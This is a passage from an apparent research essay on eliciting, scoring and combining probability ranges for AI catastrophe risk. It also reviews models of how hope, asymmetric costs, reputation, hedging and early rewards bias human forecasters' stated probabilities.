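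A respondent who can't say how likely each value is has only the range. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes this as the robust Bayesian perspective, in which the true distribution lies somewhere in a set but nobody knows where. The respondent may quote the same prices as Walley's bettor, but Walley's account doesn't require a true probability to exist. That is an advantage when estimating the chance of AI catastrophe, because it is hard to say what would make 8% true and 14% false.

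She might also mean that she expects her probability to settle between 5% and 20% after another year of reading. She can still have a precise probability today, and it should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to reach each. If she expects to end up at either 5% or 20%, and her probability today is 10%, she must think 5% is twice as likely as 20%. The more she expects to learn, the wider the interval. If she imagines living until 2100 and seeing what happened, she should answer "0% to 100%", even if her probability today is exactly 10%.

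All three readings differ from a quantity interval such as "2030 to 2045, with 80% confidence". The year in which a milestone arrives will fall inside or outside that range. A catastrophe will either happen or not, so no observation can fall between 5% and 20%, and none of the three readings attaches a confidence level to the endpoints. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, ask what it means to say that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 30%, and find several overlapping meanings in the literature. They concentrate on another meaning, in which the chance itself varies from case to case, as with a series of coins that have different biases. A survey that accepts ranges without specifying what they mean will collect answers with different meanings.

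### Grading a range for a number or date

Because the truth eventually falls inside or outside a quantity interval, an analyst can count how often a group's intervals succeed. Falconer and colleagues report studies in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. Counting successes alone, however, would favour a forecaster who always answered "2027 to 3000". The interval score, which Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, sets out, also charges for width:

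score = (upper end − lower end) + (2/α) × (distance by which the interval misses)

Here α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the interval. At 80% confidence α is 0.2, so each year by which the interval misses the outcome adds 10 points to the score, and lower scores are better.

Suppose one forecaster predicts that a milestone will arrive between 2030 and 2045, and another predicts between 2028 and 2060, both with 80% confidence. If it arrives in 2038, both intervals contain it, and each forecaster's score is the width of their interval, 15 for the first and 32 for the second. If it arrives in 2048, the narrower interval misses by three years and scores 15 + 30 = 45, while the wider one still scores 32.

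With a multiplier of 10, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her honest 80% interval. Moving the upper end one year later adds 1 point to her penalty whatever happens, and removes 10 points if the milestone arrives after that year. The move therefore lowers her expected penalty only if she thinks the chance of a later arrival is above 10%. She should stop where 10% of her probability lies beyond the upper end and, by the same reasoning, leave 10% below the lower end.

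An analyst can sometimes work out a forecaster's minimum score before the milestone arrives. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2050, the forecaster who answered "2030 to 2045" will score above 65.

### Why probability intervals need a different test

The interval score does not work for "5% to 20%", because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and so always falls outside the interval, by 0.05 if the event does not happen and by 0.8 if it does. With α at 0.2, the score also rewards odd answers. Someone who is certain that the probability is exactly 5% does best by answering "0% to 0%", and someone certain that it is 15% does best by answering "0% to 100%".

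Analysts can check probability intervals in batches. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of intervals as calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster answers "5% to 20%" to each of 20 questions, the set is calibrated if between 1 and 4 of the events happen. The paper notes that a forecaster who answers "0% to 100%" every time always passes. To reward informative answers, a scoring rule would have to penalize imprecision, as the interval score penalizes width, and still make honest reporting the best choice.

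### The impossibility result

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. The Brier score is strictly proper for single numbers, since no other answer does as well as the honest one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result slightly and spell out the properties that no rule can combine:

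- The score is a single number.
- It depends only on the interval and on whether the event happened.
- It changes gradually as the interval changes.
- Every respondent, whether her interval is narrow or wide, finds her own interval to be the only best answer.

They also assume that a respondent who finds one answer acceptable can't reject another that scores at least as well whatever happens.

The conflict has a geometric explanation. Any answer to a yes-or-no question has two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. Nobody should give an answer that another answer beats in both cases. Among the remaining answers, a higher penalty in one case comes with a lower penalty in the other, so their pairs of penalties all lie along a single line. Precise probabilities fit on a line because they run from 0 to 1. Intervals fill an area because their two ends can move separately,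 and any continuous rule that maps this area onto a line must give two different intervals the same pair of penalties. Someone who believes one of those intervals has no reason to report it instead of the other.

Grading an interval by the Brier score of its midpoint ignores the interval's width. The answers "5% to 20%", "0% to 25%" and "exactly 12.5%" all score about 0.016 if the event doesn't happen and 0.766 if it does, so the score gives a respondent no reason to report one width rather than another.

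### Replies to the result

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider which property to give up. Letting the score jump occasionally doesn't help, because the proof shows it would have to jump almost everywhere. In connection with the philosopher James Joyce, they discuss another option, which is to give an interval a range of scores, one for each probability in it. "5% to 20%" would then have a Brier score between 0.64 and 0.9025 if the event happened. But these ranges often overlap, so they may not show which of two forecasters did better.

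Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose dropping the word "only" from the last property, so that a respondent finds her own interval to be one of the best answers, possibly tied with others. They prove that, under a few further conditions, such as that intervals closer to the truth must score better, every remaining rule treats an interval as if it were one number inside it. They accept this because, in their view, imprecision reflects the quality of a person's evidence and not her closeness to the truth. Someone who has tossed a coin dozens of times and found it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it, even if both would bet on heads at even odds. This is a reasonable defence of holding imprecise beliefs, but it doesn't help a survey team that wants respondents to report their imprecision honestly. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler concede that the midpoint rule is useless to an experimenter.

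Konek penalises a forecaster both for accepting a bet that loses and for failing to accept one that would have won. A wider interval commits her to fewer bets, so she makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. He aims to show that for any coherent set of betting attitudes, there is a rule of this type under which no other set does better in every possible outcome, but he says his paper only makes progress toward this. Even if he succeeds, different beliefs may need different rules, and a survey team has to choose a rule before it knows what its respondents believe.

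The team would also have to decide how heavily to penalize an omission relative to a mistaken acceptance, which mathematics alone can't determine. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, face the same choice with software that may give several labels, such as "car or truck", when it can't narrow the answer to one. They propose showing users pairs of result sets, one more cautious than the other, and inferring from their preferences how much precision they would give up for accuracy. In computer simulations, no comparison required more than 12 examples. They have not yet tried the procedure with people.

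Fröhlich and Williamson grade an interval by the decisions it leads to. Suppose a city can spend $10 million on flood barriers that would prevent $100 million of damage, and its planners assume the highest flood probability in any range they are given. If the forecast is "5% to 20%", they expect a loss of $20 million without the barriers, so they build them. The forecaster's score is the cost the city ends up bearing. An honest interval does at least as well as any other if the forecaster also judges performance by the worst case. But a precise forecast of 20% would lead to the same decision and therefore the same score. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that some tie of this kind exists for every decision problem. They also show that the forecast with the best score can be badly calibrated, so a forecaster may have to choose between a good score and good calibration.

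Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, avoid the impossibility by having the forecast's user communicate with the forecaster and choose at random how to use her report. They first show that if she hears nothing about how her report will be used, a proper rule has to give every report the same score. Each report has a range of expected scores for her, one for each probability she considers possible, so she can't rank the reports. The user can tell her how he will reduce the range to a decision, but if he names one exact method, she may do just as well with an untruthful report. He therefore announces only the odds with which he will choose among methods, and makes the choice after she has reported.

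In a simplified version that uses the Brier score, he will pick a random point along her interval and grade the probability at that point. If the draw falls 40% of the way from the lower end to the upper, "5% to 20%" counts as 11%. Suppose she also treats the probability as 11% for that draw when she assesses her own prospects. To match her belief at every possible draw, she has to report both ends honestly. If she answered "8% to 12%" instead, her expected penalty would rise by about 0.0016.

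The theorem's weak point is its assumption that she adopts his method for resolving her own uncertainty. A forecaster who privately settles on 10% for betting does best by answering "exactly 10%", whatever the draw. The theorem therefore covers only people who have no method of their own for choosing a number. The method also needs a known outcome, so it could work for next year's AI benchmarks but not for extinction by 2100.

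### Combining three answers

Suppose that three respondents estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe as 2% to 10%, 5% to 40%, and 0.1% to 1%. The simplest summary averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, which gives about 2.4% to 17%. According to Konek, the Delphi group, which ran a collection of American COVID-19 forecasts, initially combined its quantity intervals this way. By November 2021 it was using the ten models with the best interval scores over the previous 12 weeks and giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Nobody can calculate such weights for forecasts about 2100, because those forecasts can't be scored yet.

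The average uses every answer and shows how imprecise the respondents typically are, since its width is the average of their widths. But it doesn't show how much they disagree. Three people who all answered "2.4% to 17%" would produce the same average, while here one respondent's entire interval, "0.1% to 1%", lies below it. Large numbers also dominate the average. If the most optimistic respondent lowered her lower end from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average would barely change. Taking geometric means of the ends instead gives proportional differences equal weight and produces 1% to 7.4%, with an upper end less than half as high.

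The envelope runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, here 0.1% to 40%. It covers every probability that any respondent considers possible. In betting terms, its ends are the prices at which all three would agree to trade. But one extreme answer can set each end, regardless of how many people gave it, and adding respondents can never narrow the envelope. In a survey of thousands, it would probably approach 0% to 100%. The envelope also does not distinguish disagreement from imprecision, because three people with precise probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 40% would produce the same one. Singh and colleagues point out that a set of probabilities can represent either one uncertain forecaster or several precise ones who disagree.

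The intersection contains the probabilities that fit every answer. The answers "2% to 10%" and "5% to 40%" share the range from 5% to 10%, but neither overlaps with "0.1% to 1%", so the intersection of all three is empty. If each interval is meant to contain the same true probability, at least one of them is wrong. An empty intersection shows that imprecision alone can't account for the disagreement, but it discards almost everything else about the individual answers. A trader could exploit the disagreement by selling a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens to the respondent who answered "5% to 40%" for $5, and buying an identical one from the respondent who answered "0.1% to 1%" for $1. The trader would keep $4 whether or not the event happened.

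An analyst could instead widen the answers before comparing them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides an assessment into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which together add up to one. If we read "5% to 40%" this way, the parts are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. To allow for an unreliable expert, Lohn multiplies both kinds of certainty by the expert's reliability and assigns the rest to ignorance. If we treat all three respondents as 50% reliable, their answers become 1% to 55%, 2.5% to 70%, and 0.05% to 50.5%. These ranges overlap from 2.5% to 50.5%, but only because we assumed a reliability that nobody can check for long-range questions. Lohn also warns that when experts conflict, the numbers produced by combining their evidence can't always be used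 as bounds on a probability.

### Do ranges let respondents avoid commitment?

A sceptic could object that a respondent who gives a range is avoiding a commitment. A respondent who answers "0% to 100%" commits to nothing, passes every calibration check, and hides any bias linked to her preferences. Some people in the dementia study gave ranges nearly that wide. The replies to the impossibility result offer no practical way to penalise overly wide ranges in a survey about distant events.

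The objection is much weaker against an answer like "5% to 20%". A respondent who gives that range denies both that the risk is negligible and that catastrophe is likely, and if she gives ranges for many questions, the outcomes could show that she was wrong. If the question concerns 2100, a single number would commit her to little more than the range does, because nobody can score "10%" soon either.

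Defenders of ranges reply that a forced single number implies precision the expert doesn't have. Lohn gives an example in which two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. The first assigns a certainty of 0.25 to catastrophe and 0.75 to no catastrophe, leaving nothing to ignorance. The second assigns only 0.001 and 0.003, leaving 0.996 to ignorance. The second expert's 25% comes from comparing two tiny amounts of evidence, but a policymaker who sees only the 25% can't tell the experts apart. The dementia study gives some reason to think that ordinary single answers often hide such differences.

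The reply is right about how to record beliefs, although it doesn't show that wide answers are honest. How much a range hinders the person who has to act on it depends on the decision. Suppose a government will require an expensive safeguard if the chance of disaster exceeds some threshold. A range of 5% to 20% supports the requirement if the threshold is 3%, opposes it if the threshold is 30%, and doesn't settle the question if the threshold is 10%. A single answer of 12% would settle that last case, but if the respondent would have been just as comfortable writing 8%, the government would be acting on a difference she doesn't believe in.

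## How a preference changes a stated probability

A respondent's preference can change what she believes, or only the number she gives. Economists and psychologists have proposed mechanisms of both kinds, some of which raise the stated probability of a feared event while others lower it.

### A belief tilted by hope

Someone who expects a disaster is anxious today, so she would feel better now if she thought the disaster unlikely. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, model a person who chooses her beliefs to feel as good as possible about the future, but who pays a cost for departing from the evidence. Let p be the probability an unbiased observer would give to a feared event, and q the probability she adopts. She picks the q that minimises

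qD + (1/θ) × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term is her dread, where D is how much worse the event would be for her than its absence. The second is the penalty for believing q. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as the evidence contradicts her belief more plainly. The constant θ measures how easily she can deceive herself. If θ is close to zero, even a small distortion carries a large penalty, and if it is very large, she can believe almost anything.

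Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − θD

Both sides of the equation are log-odds, the natural logarithms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Hope lowers the log-odds of a feared event by θD, whatever the starting probability. If θD is 0.5, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.067, and a 10% belief becomes about 6%. For a desired event, hope raises the log-odds by the same amount, and 10% becomes about 15%.

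She stops at about 6% because lowering the probability further would add more discomfort than it removes. If θ is 1 and D is 0.5, her total discomfort is 0.050 at her honest estimate of 10%, 0.040 at 6.3% and 0.061 at 2%.

Caplin and Leahy stress that wishful thinking is "not magical thinking", because unlikely events stay unlikely and impossible ones stay impossible. The same shift of 0.5 lowers a 50% belief to 38% but a 1% belief only to 0.6%. For a rare catastrophe, though, the proportional change matters more than the change in percentage points. If a government calculates the expected loss by multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake, the drop from 1% to 0.6% would lower its estimate by about 40%.

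The model predicts the most distortion when payoffs differ greatly and people have several theories but little evidence to choose between them, which describes AI catastrophe fairly well. But D measures how the prospect makes a person feel now, and someone can judge extinction the worst possible outcome while rarely feeling anxious about it. So we can't use the severity of the disaster to infer how much her stated probability shifts.

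The right value of p is also unclear when experts disagree. Caplin and Leahy suggest treating p as mainstream opinion. The person then chooses which expert to believe, and finds it harder to believe one whose view is far from the consensus. Under this interpretation, the formula describes how far hope moves her from the consensus, which could be wrong.

In a second version of the model, people distort the meaning of new evidence and then update their beliefs correctly on that distorted meaning. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and the system passes a safety test that 80% of safe systems and 40% of dangerous ones would pass. Her probability should fall to 5.3%. If hope leads her to think that 90% of safe systems and only 30% of dangerous ones would pass, it falls to 3.6%. Her arithmetic is correct, so a colleague could find the error only by questioning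 her view of the test. Caplin and Leahy show that this version can also produce polarisation, in which two people with different starting beliefs see the same evidence and their beliefs move further apart.

People's beliefs can also be distorted toward the outcomes they fear. The economists Hansen and Sargent model people who worry that their understanding of the world is mistaken and therefore prepare for worse outcomes than it implies. Their mathematics is nearly the same as in the hopeful model, but with the sign of θ reversed, so a shift of 0.5 would raise the probability of the feared outcome from 10% to 15%. Caplin and Leahy think psychological evidence supports each model and leave open when each applies. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) found wishful thinking about electric shocks and monetary losses but not about monetary gains,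 which gives some support to the hopeful model for feared outcomes.

### Why cheap mistakes allow more hope

Caplin and Leahy's person judges her options by the belief she has adopted, so the harm her optimism may later do her does not restrain her. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, count that harm against optimism. In their model, a person's beliefs maximise her average well-being over her life. Optimism makes waiting for the future more pleasant, but it also leads to worse decisions, whose results depend on the true probabilities.

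They find that a small bias typically brings a noticeable gain in comfort at almost no cost. To see why, suppose that believing a disaster is b percentage points less likely than it is saves kb in dread and costs cb² through worse decisions. The best bias is then

b = k/(2c)

The bias is above zero whenever hope brings her any comfort. If her decisions depend half as much on the estimate, c halves and the bias doubles.

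Most people make few decisions that depend on their probability of an AI catastrophe, and an individual who misjudges it suffers little of the resulting harm. The restraint on bias in this model would therefore be weak. It might be weak even for an official whose estimate affects millions of people, because c includes only the harm the official personally suffers. The model predicts less bias when a respondent has to use her estimate for something that matters to her, such as planning her savings or choosing a career.

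The two models also differ in how paying for accuracy affects beliefs. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, payment reduces the bias by making false beliefs more expensive. It gives the person in Caplin and Leahy's model no reason to change her mind, because she already believes she is accurate. Brunnermeier and Parker also allow a person to believe that a possible event is impossible, whereas Caplin and Leahy's formula never reduces a positive probability to zero. Survey answers of 0% can't show which model is right, because a respondent who believes 0.3% may round down.

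### A hopeful guess without a changed belief

Hope can also affect people's answers when their beliefs are accurate. In 2010, Windschitl and colleagues proposed that people lean toward the outcome they want when a forecast feels like a guess. In the experiments they had in mind, participants learn how many cards in a deck are marked and then predict whether the next card will be marked. If half the cards are marked, "yes" and "no" are equally defensible, so a participant who wins money on marked cards may as well say yes. A participant asked for a percentage instead can answer 50% without guessing.

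On that account, bias is smaller in likelihood judgements because they usually use a finer scale. Park and colleagues think the scale is not the crucial difference, since both questions in their basketball experiment offered the same two options. They think instead that asking for a prediction seems to invite hunches. Once a hunch seems acceptable, motives such as wanting to feel good about the future or to show support for one side can influence it.

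People's predictions can conflict with the probabilities they assign. Park and colleagues cite a study of oil exploration in which many industry experts predicted that a well would succeed after putting its chance of success below 30%. The experts may have hoped to find oil, but the comparison doesn't show that hope caused the mismatch.

A yes-or-no question about AI catastrophe would reveal little of this bias. A respondent who thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance will predict "no" whether or not hope affects her. The effect should be easier to see on questions where people's estimates are closer to 50%, such as whether AI will outperform people at a given job by 2035.

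Even when a survey asks for a probability, a respondent whose belief is consistent with any value from 4% to 15% has some room for a hopeful guess. Hope could move her answer toward 4%, but she would have no reason to answer 1%, which she considers too low. Park and colleagues did not test this extension of their account.

A survey that accepts ranges could help to show whether hope has changed a respondent's belief or only the number she picks. If hope affects only which number she picks from a range of 4% to 15%, she should give the full range when the form allows it. If hope has already lowered her belief by 0.5 in log-odds, both ends of that range will have dropped, to roughly 2.5% and 10%.

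### Unequal costs of error

A respondent may also think about what will happen if her number is wrong. People may fail to prepare for a danger she underestimates, or take unnecessary precautions against one she overestimates. If underestimating the danger seems worse to her, she has a reason to state a higher probability than she believes.

The brief calculation from the Brier score extends easily to this case. Suppose she believes p, states q, and treats an error as w times as serious if the event happens. Her expected penalty is

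wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative is zero when wp(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so her best answer is

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p)

If her probability p is 5% and w is 4, she should state 0.20/1.15, or about 17%. The weight multiplies her odds by w, which adds ln w to her log-odds. Any other proper scoring rule would give the same answer, because weighting the penalty this way has the same effect as replacing p with the higher probability.

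A leading explanation of the severity effect is that underestimating the probability of a disaster can do more harm than overestimating it. Park and colleagues list the experiment by Harris and colleagues among several studies that explain pessimistic forecasts this way. The event in that experiment was controllable, which matters because an estimate can guide precautions only if someone can affect the outcome. If nobody could do anything about a disaster, underestimating its probability would not leave people less prepared.

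People can influence whether AI causes a catastrophe, so the explanation could apply to estimates of that risk. It can also predict a downward shift. A scientist may think that a false alarm would discredit the field and make the public ignore later warnings. If she considers a false alarm four times as bad as missing the danger, w is 1/4 and her 5% becomes 1.3%. For most catastrophes, however, people would probably worry more about missing the danger.

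An answer of 17% would be dishonest if she knows that she believes 5% and raises the number deliberately. But she might not distinguish how likely the danger is from how seriously to take it, and answer the first question as though it were the second. Then asking her to be honest would have little effect, but asking separately about the probability and the need for precautions might change her answer.

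Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, argue that caution doesn't require inflated estimates. A cautious decision-maker can start from an unbiased estimate and still choose the safe option. Inflating the estimate can make her count the same concern twice. If a government considers a missed disaster nine times as costly as an unnecessary safeguard, it should require the safeguard when the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. If an expert believes the chance is 5% but states 17% to be careful, the government will require a safeguard that its own weighing of the costs doesn't support.

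The similarity with hope makes the two hard to separate. If the evidence supports p, and both hope and unequal costs affect the answer, the stated log-odds are

ln(p/(1 − p)) − θD + ln w

With a hopeful shift of 0.5 and a w of about 1.65, the two adjustments cancel. If a respondent's evidence supports 10%, hope lowers her belief to 6% and caution raises her answer back to 10%. The average bias in a survey could likewise be near zero despite large biases in both directions.

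### Advocacy, reputation and money

Respondents may also gain or lose by what they say. The number that best serves an advocate's purpose depends on how her audience will react to it. Two people who equally dread an AI catastrophe could shift their answers in opposite directions. One might say 30% to persuade a government to act, and the other might say 3% so that officials won't dismiss her. We can't tell from either shift which outcome the speaker wants unless we also know how she expects her audience to react.

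Most people would limit how far they shift their answers. Hoga and Lehmann cite Abeler and colleagues' finding that people care about being honest and about appearing honest. An advocate who believes the probability is 10% may therefore be comfortable saying 15% but not 60%. She has more room to shift her answer if her belief is imprecise.

Concern for reputation may lead forecasters to stand out from the crowd if they are competing for attention, or to move closer to the crowd if they fear having the worst forecast. Hoga and Lehmann also describe what Lerch and colleagues called the forecaster's dilemma, in which someone who always predicts disaster can look more accurate than a skilled forecaster. After a crisis, people look for those who predicted it, but they rarely check old warnings when nothing has happened.

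The formula for unequal costs also applies here, where w is how many times as much attention the forecast receives if the event happens as if it doesn't. If a disaster would bring three times the attention, a forecaster who believes 5% does best by stating about 14%. An expert may also expect more blame for missing a disaster than for exaggerating its probability, which again raises w.

Extinction is again an exception, since nobody would be left to judge the forecaster. This makes w zero in the formula, so the best report is 0%. A forecaster who cares only about reputation would therefore overstate the chance of a disaster that humanity survives but understate the chance of extinction.

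A financial stake in an outcome can change the probability a person reports, even when a survey pays only for accuracy. Armantier and Treich, whom Hoga and Lehmann cite, found in experiments that people use probability reports to hedge, meaning that they arrange to be paid more when they would otherwise be worse off. Hedging pushes reports in the opposite direction from wishful thinking. Suppose an office worker believes there is a 10% chance that AI will eliminate her job within five years. A higher answer pays her more if she loses the job. If an extra dollar would be worth one and a half times as much to her in that case, her best report is about 14%. A shareholder who will become rich if AI succeeds has an incentive to understate the chance of success, because an extra dollar will matter less to him if it does.

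### Rewards that arrive sooner if the event happens

Hoga and Lehmann show that a forecaster who doesn't care whether an event happens can still have a reason to misreport if she prefers earlier rewards to later ones. Many forecasting questions are about whether something will happen before a deadline. If it happens early, the organisers can score the forecast at once, but a forecaster who predicted that it wouldn't happen has to wait until the deadline to be proved right.

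Their example is a best-of-three contest in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the series in the second game or the third, while her opponent Bob needs both. A forecaster believes that Alice will win the series with probability p, and that she will do so in the second game with probability e. The forecaster values a reward after the second game 1 + r times as much as the same reward after the third. If she states G, her expected Brier penalty is

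[e(1 + r) + (p − e)](1 − G)² + (1 − p)G²

The bracket simplifies to p + er. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(p + er)(1 − G) = (1 − p)G

and therefore

G = (p + er)/(1 + er)

If p is 50%, e is 20% and r is 0.5, then er is 0.1, and the best report is 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5%. The forecaster may not care who wins, but she still overstates Alice's chances.

This is the formula for unequal costs with w = 1 + re/p, where e/p is the share of the event's probability that falls early. Here it is 40%, so w is 1.2. If the forecaster doesn't discount later rewards, or if the event can't happen early, w is 1 and the forecaster does best by reporting their true probability. If only a "no" can settle the question early, as with whether Bob will win, the forecaster should instead understate the probability.

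A similar result holds for forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that an AI milestone will arrive within 20 years and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. Hoga and Lehmann grade her forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors of her stated probabilities over time. If she discounts rewards at a continuous rate of 5% a year and receives her score when the milestone arrives, she does best by reporting a 62% chance that it arrives in the first ten years, although she believes the chance is 50%. Her reported median is then about 7.6 years away instead of 10.

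The incentive could make forecasters overstate the probability of both a feared AI disaster and a wanted AI breakthrough, as long as each could happen before the deadline. An analyst might mistake the result for wishful thinking if they looked only at breakthroughs, or for a severity effect if they looked only at disasters.

### The Metaculus test

Hoga and Lehmann tested their theory with 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after a question resolves. They classified 775 as resolving on a fixed date, such as which party would control the Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve early only if the event happened, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land link between Crimea and Russia before 2024. If forecasters respond to early rewards, they should overstate probabilities in the second group but not the first.

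The main analysis covered about 215,000 predictions by 202 active forecasters. When they said 25%, the event occurred 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on questions that could resolve early. For a fairer comparison, Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question and weighted the predictions so that both kinds covered similar topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, the fitted average forecast was 32.9% with a fixed date and 36.4% with possible early resolution. For events that happened 70% of the time, forecasters stated close to 70% with a fixed date and about 79% with possible early resolution. The slopes of the two calibration lines differed significantly (p < 0.001), and the difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first or last forecast on a question.

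The evidence is weaker at the low probabilities that matter most for AI catastrophe. In the unadjusted comparison, Hoga and Lehmann's regression coefficients imply that events given a 10% chance happened about 3.7 percentage points less often if they could resolve early. Adjusting for forecasters and topics reduces that gap to 0.3 points, while the gap at 70% remains about 8 points. They suspect that a general tendency to overstate small chances hides the effect at low probabilities, but the data don't establish that.

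Hoga and Lehmann also acknowledge that another bias about such events could produce the same pattern. Forecasters might, for example, expect change too soon. They reply that the distortion appears to reverse when an early resolution would mean "no", which they consider hard to explain by a cognitive bias. The reversal is some evidence against a tendency to overrate whatever event a question names. It is weaker evidence against a tendency to expect change too soon, because someone who overestimates the chance of an upheaval will underestimate the chance that things stay as they are. The reversed pattern was also less clear, and came from only 197 questions, mostly about competitions.

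The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that discounting alone explains it. Going from 70% to 79% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. For discounting alone to cause that, forecasters would have to value early points at least 60% more than points at the deadline, even though the median forecast horizon was only 118 days. People can be that impatient, but other causes may well contribute.

Hoga and Lehmann expect larger distortions over longer periods, since there is more time to discount. Their data can't confirm this because most long-range questions had not resolved, and they warn against assuming the distortion they measured would be the same size in other settings. Only 2% to 3% of the predictions concerned AI. Ordinary surveys of AI researchers don't score predictions, so the incentive would have to come from informal reputation, such as the credit a public figure gets when a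 bold prediction soon comes true.

### What would separate the explanations

When people with stronger fears give higher or lower probabilities, a researcher can't tell why from the direction alone. She has to change something that only one explanation depends on.

| Explanation | What changes | Direction for a feared AI outcome | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope tilts the belief | Belief | Down | The shift persists in private, affects both ends of a range, and also appears in decisions |
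| Worry about being mistaken tilts the belief | Belief | Up | The same signs, with the shift reversed |
| Hope influences a guess | Answer | Down | The shift is larger for predictions than for likelihoods, and shrinks when people can give a range |
| Missing a danger seems worse than a false alarm | Answer, perhaps unknowingly | Up | The shift shrinks when nobody can act on the estimate, or when a separate question asks about precautions |
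| The respondent wants to influence an audience | Answer | Either | The shift changes with the audience and shrinks when answers are anonymous |
| A disaster would bring more attention or blame | Answer | Up if people survive, down for extinction | The shift shrinks when nobody can link the forecast to its author |
| Payment for accuracy serves as a hedge | Answer | Up | The shift appears only with payment, and depends on the respondent's finances |
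| Rewards arrive sooner if the event happens | Answer | Up | The shift disappears when all rewards arrive on one date, and is the same for wanted events |

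## How the effect is measured, and its size outside AI

Sports fans usually expect their own team to win. Krizan and Windschitl cite a study of more than 1,000 soccer fans, 93% of whom predicted a win for their favourite team. They also cite an analysis of American presidential elections in which the correlation between voters' preferences and forecasts ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. To find out how much of this is wishful thinking, researchers have to rule out the other reasons why people expect what they want.

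### Why wanting and expecting go together

As with the voters of 1932, people may come to want what they already expect, or the same knowledge may shape both their preferences and their forecasts. People also choose work that fits their expectations. An analyst who expects renewable energy to boom may join a fund that invests in it, and then her bonus depends on the boom. Krizan and Windschitl note that professional investment managers tend to expect what they prefer, but this kind of selection could explain the pattern without wishful thinking. Selection could produce the same pattern among AI researchers.

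Excessive optimism doesn't prove wishful thinking either. People may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them its risk factors. A roulette player may bet on red because black has come up five times in a row and red seems due. Some answer scales also raise estimates for any event, whether or not people want it.

Babad (1995), in *Can Accurate Knowledge Reduce Wishful Thinking in Voters' Predictions of Election Outcomes?*, asked about 3,000 Israeli voters to predict the 1992 general election. Political science students knew more than education students about some results of the previous election, but preferences had the same effect on both groups' predictions. Telling voters the earlier results didn't shrink the effect. Ignorance of past results therefore can't explain it, but voters on opposite sides could still have differed in other ways, such as whom they talked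 to and which polls they trusted.

### Assigning the preference at random

The most direct remedy is to assign preferences at random. In the basketball experiment by Park and colleagues, a coin flip assigned each student a team, so fans of one team, or students who knew more about basketball, were unlikely to end up mostly on one side. Without bias, about half the students should pick their assigned team, even if one team looks much stronger. When asked for a prediction, 75.4% did so, about 25 percentage points more than expected without bias.

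Adding a group with no stake would show whether people raise their estimates of wanted outcomes, lower their estimates of unwanted ones, or both. But the design alone can't show whether a preference changed what people believed or only what they said.

The other weakness of random assignment is that researchers can only assign preferences they can create. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, doubt that a $5 prize makes anyone care as much as people do about their health or their marriage. Strong preferences might cause a bias even if weak ones don't. Nobody can randomly assign people to dread a catastrophe, so researchers need other designs to study such outcomes.

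### Comparing people who want opposite outcomes

Researchers can instead find people who already have opposite preferences and compare their forecasts with what happened. Suppose supporters and opponents of various ballot measures estimate the chance that each will pass. Supporters say 60% on average, opponents say 45%, and half of the measures pass. On average, supporters overestimated by 10 points and opponents underestimated by 5. If 60% of the measures had passed, supporters would have been right on average and opponents 15 points too low. Without the results, an analyst would know only that the groups differed by 15 points.

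Two people with different information can reasonably give a single measure a 60% and a 45% chance of passing. Over many measures, though, a well-calibrated group's average forecast should match the share that passes. If two groups consistently differ by 15 points, at least one of them is making an error, which a correlation between wanting and expecting wouldn't show on its own. The difference doesn't show that desire caused the error, because supporters may have heard more of the arguments in favour of each measure.

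Both groups may also share a tendency to overstate the chance of any outcome named in a question. If everyone overstates by 2.5 points, and wanting an outcome adds 7.5 points while not wanting it subtracts 7.5, the averages will again be 60% and 45%. Estimates from people with no preference could help decide between the explanations, because they should average 52.5% if everyone shares the tendency and 50% if nobody does.

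This design needs many resolved questions. With 100 independent measures that each have an even chance, the share that passes will often be 45% or 55% by luck alone, which is enough to change the split of the 15-point gap from 10 and 5 to 15 and 0. If the measures are all voted on the same day, a single swing in public mood can affect most of them, and the 100 results may count for far fewer independent ones. The size of the gap doesn't depend on this luck, because both groups answered the same questions.

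### Following people whose stake changes

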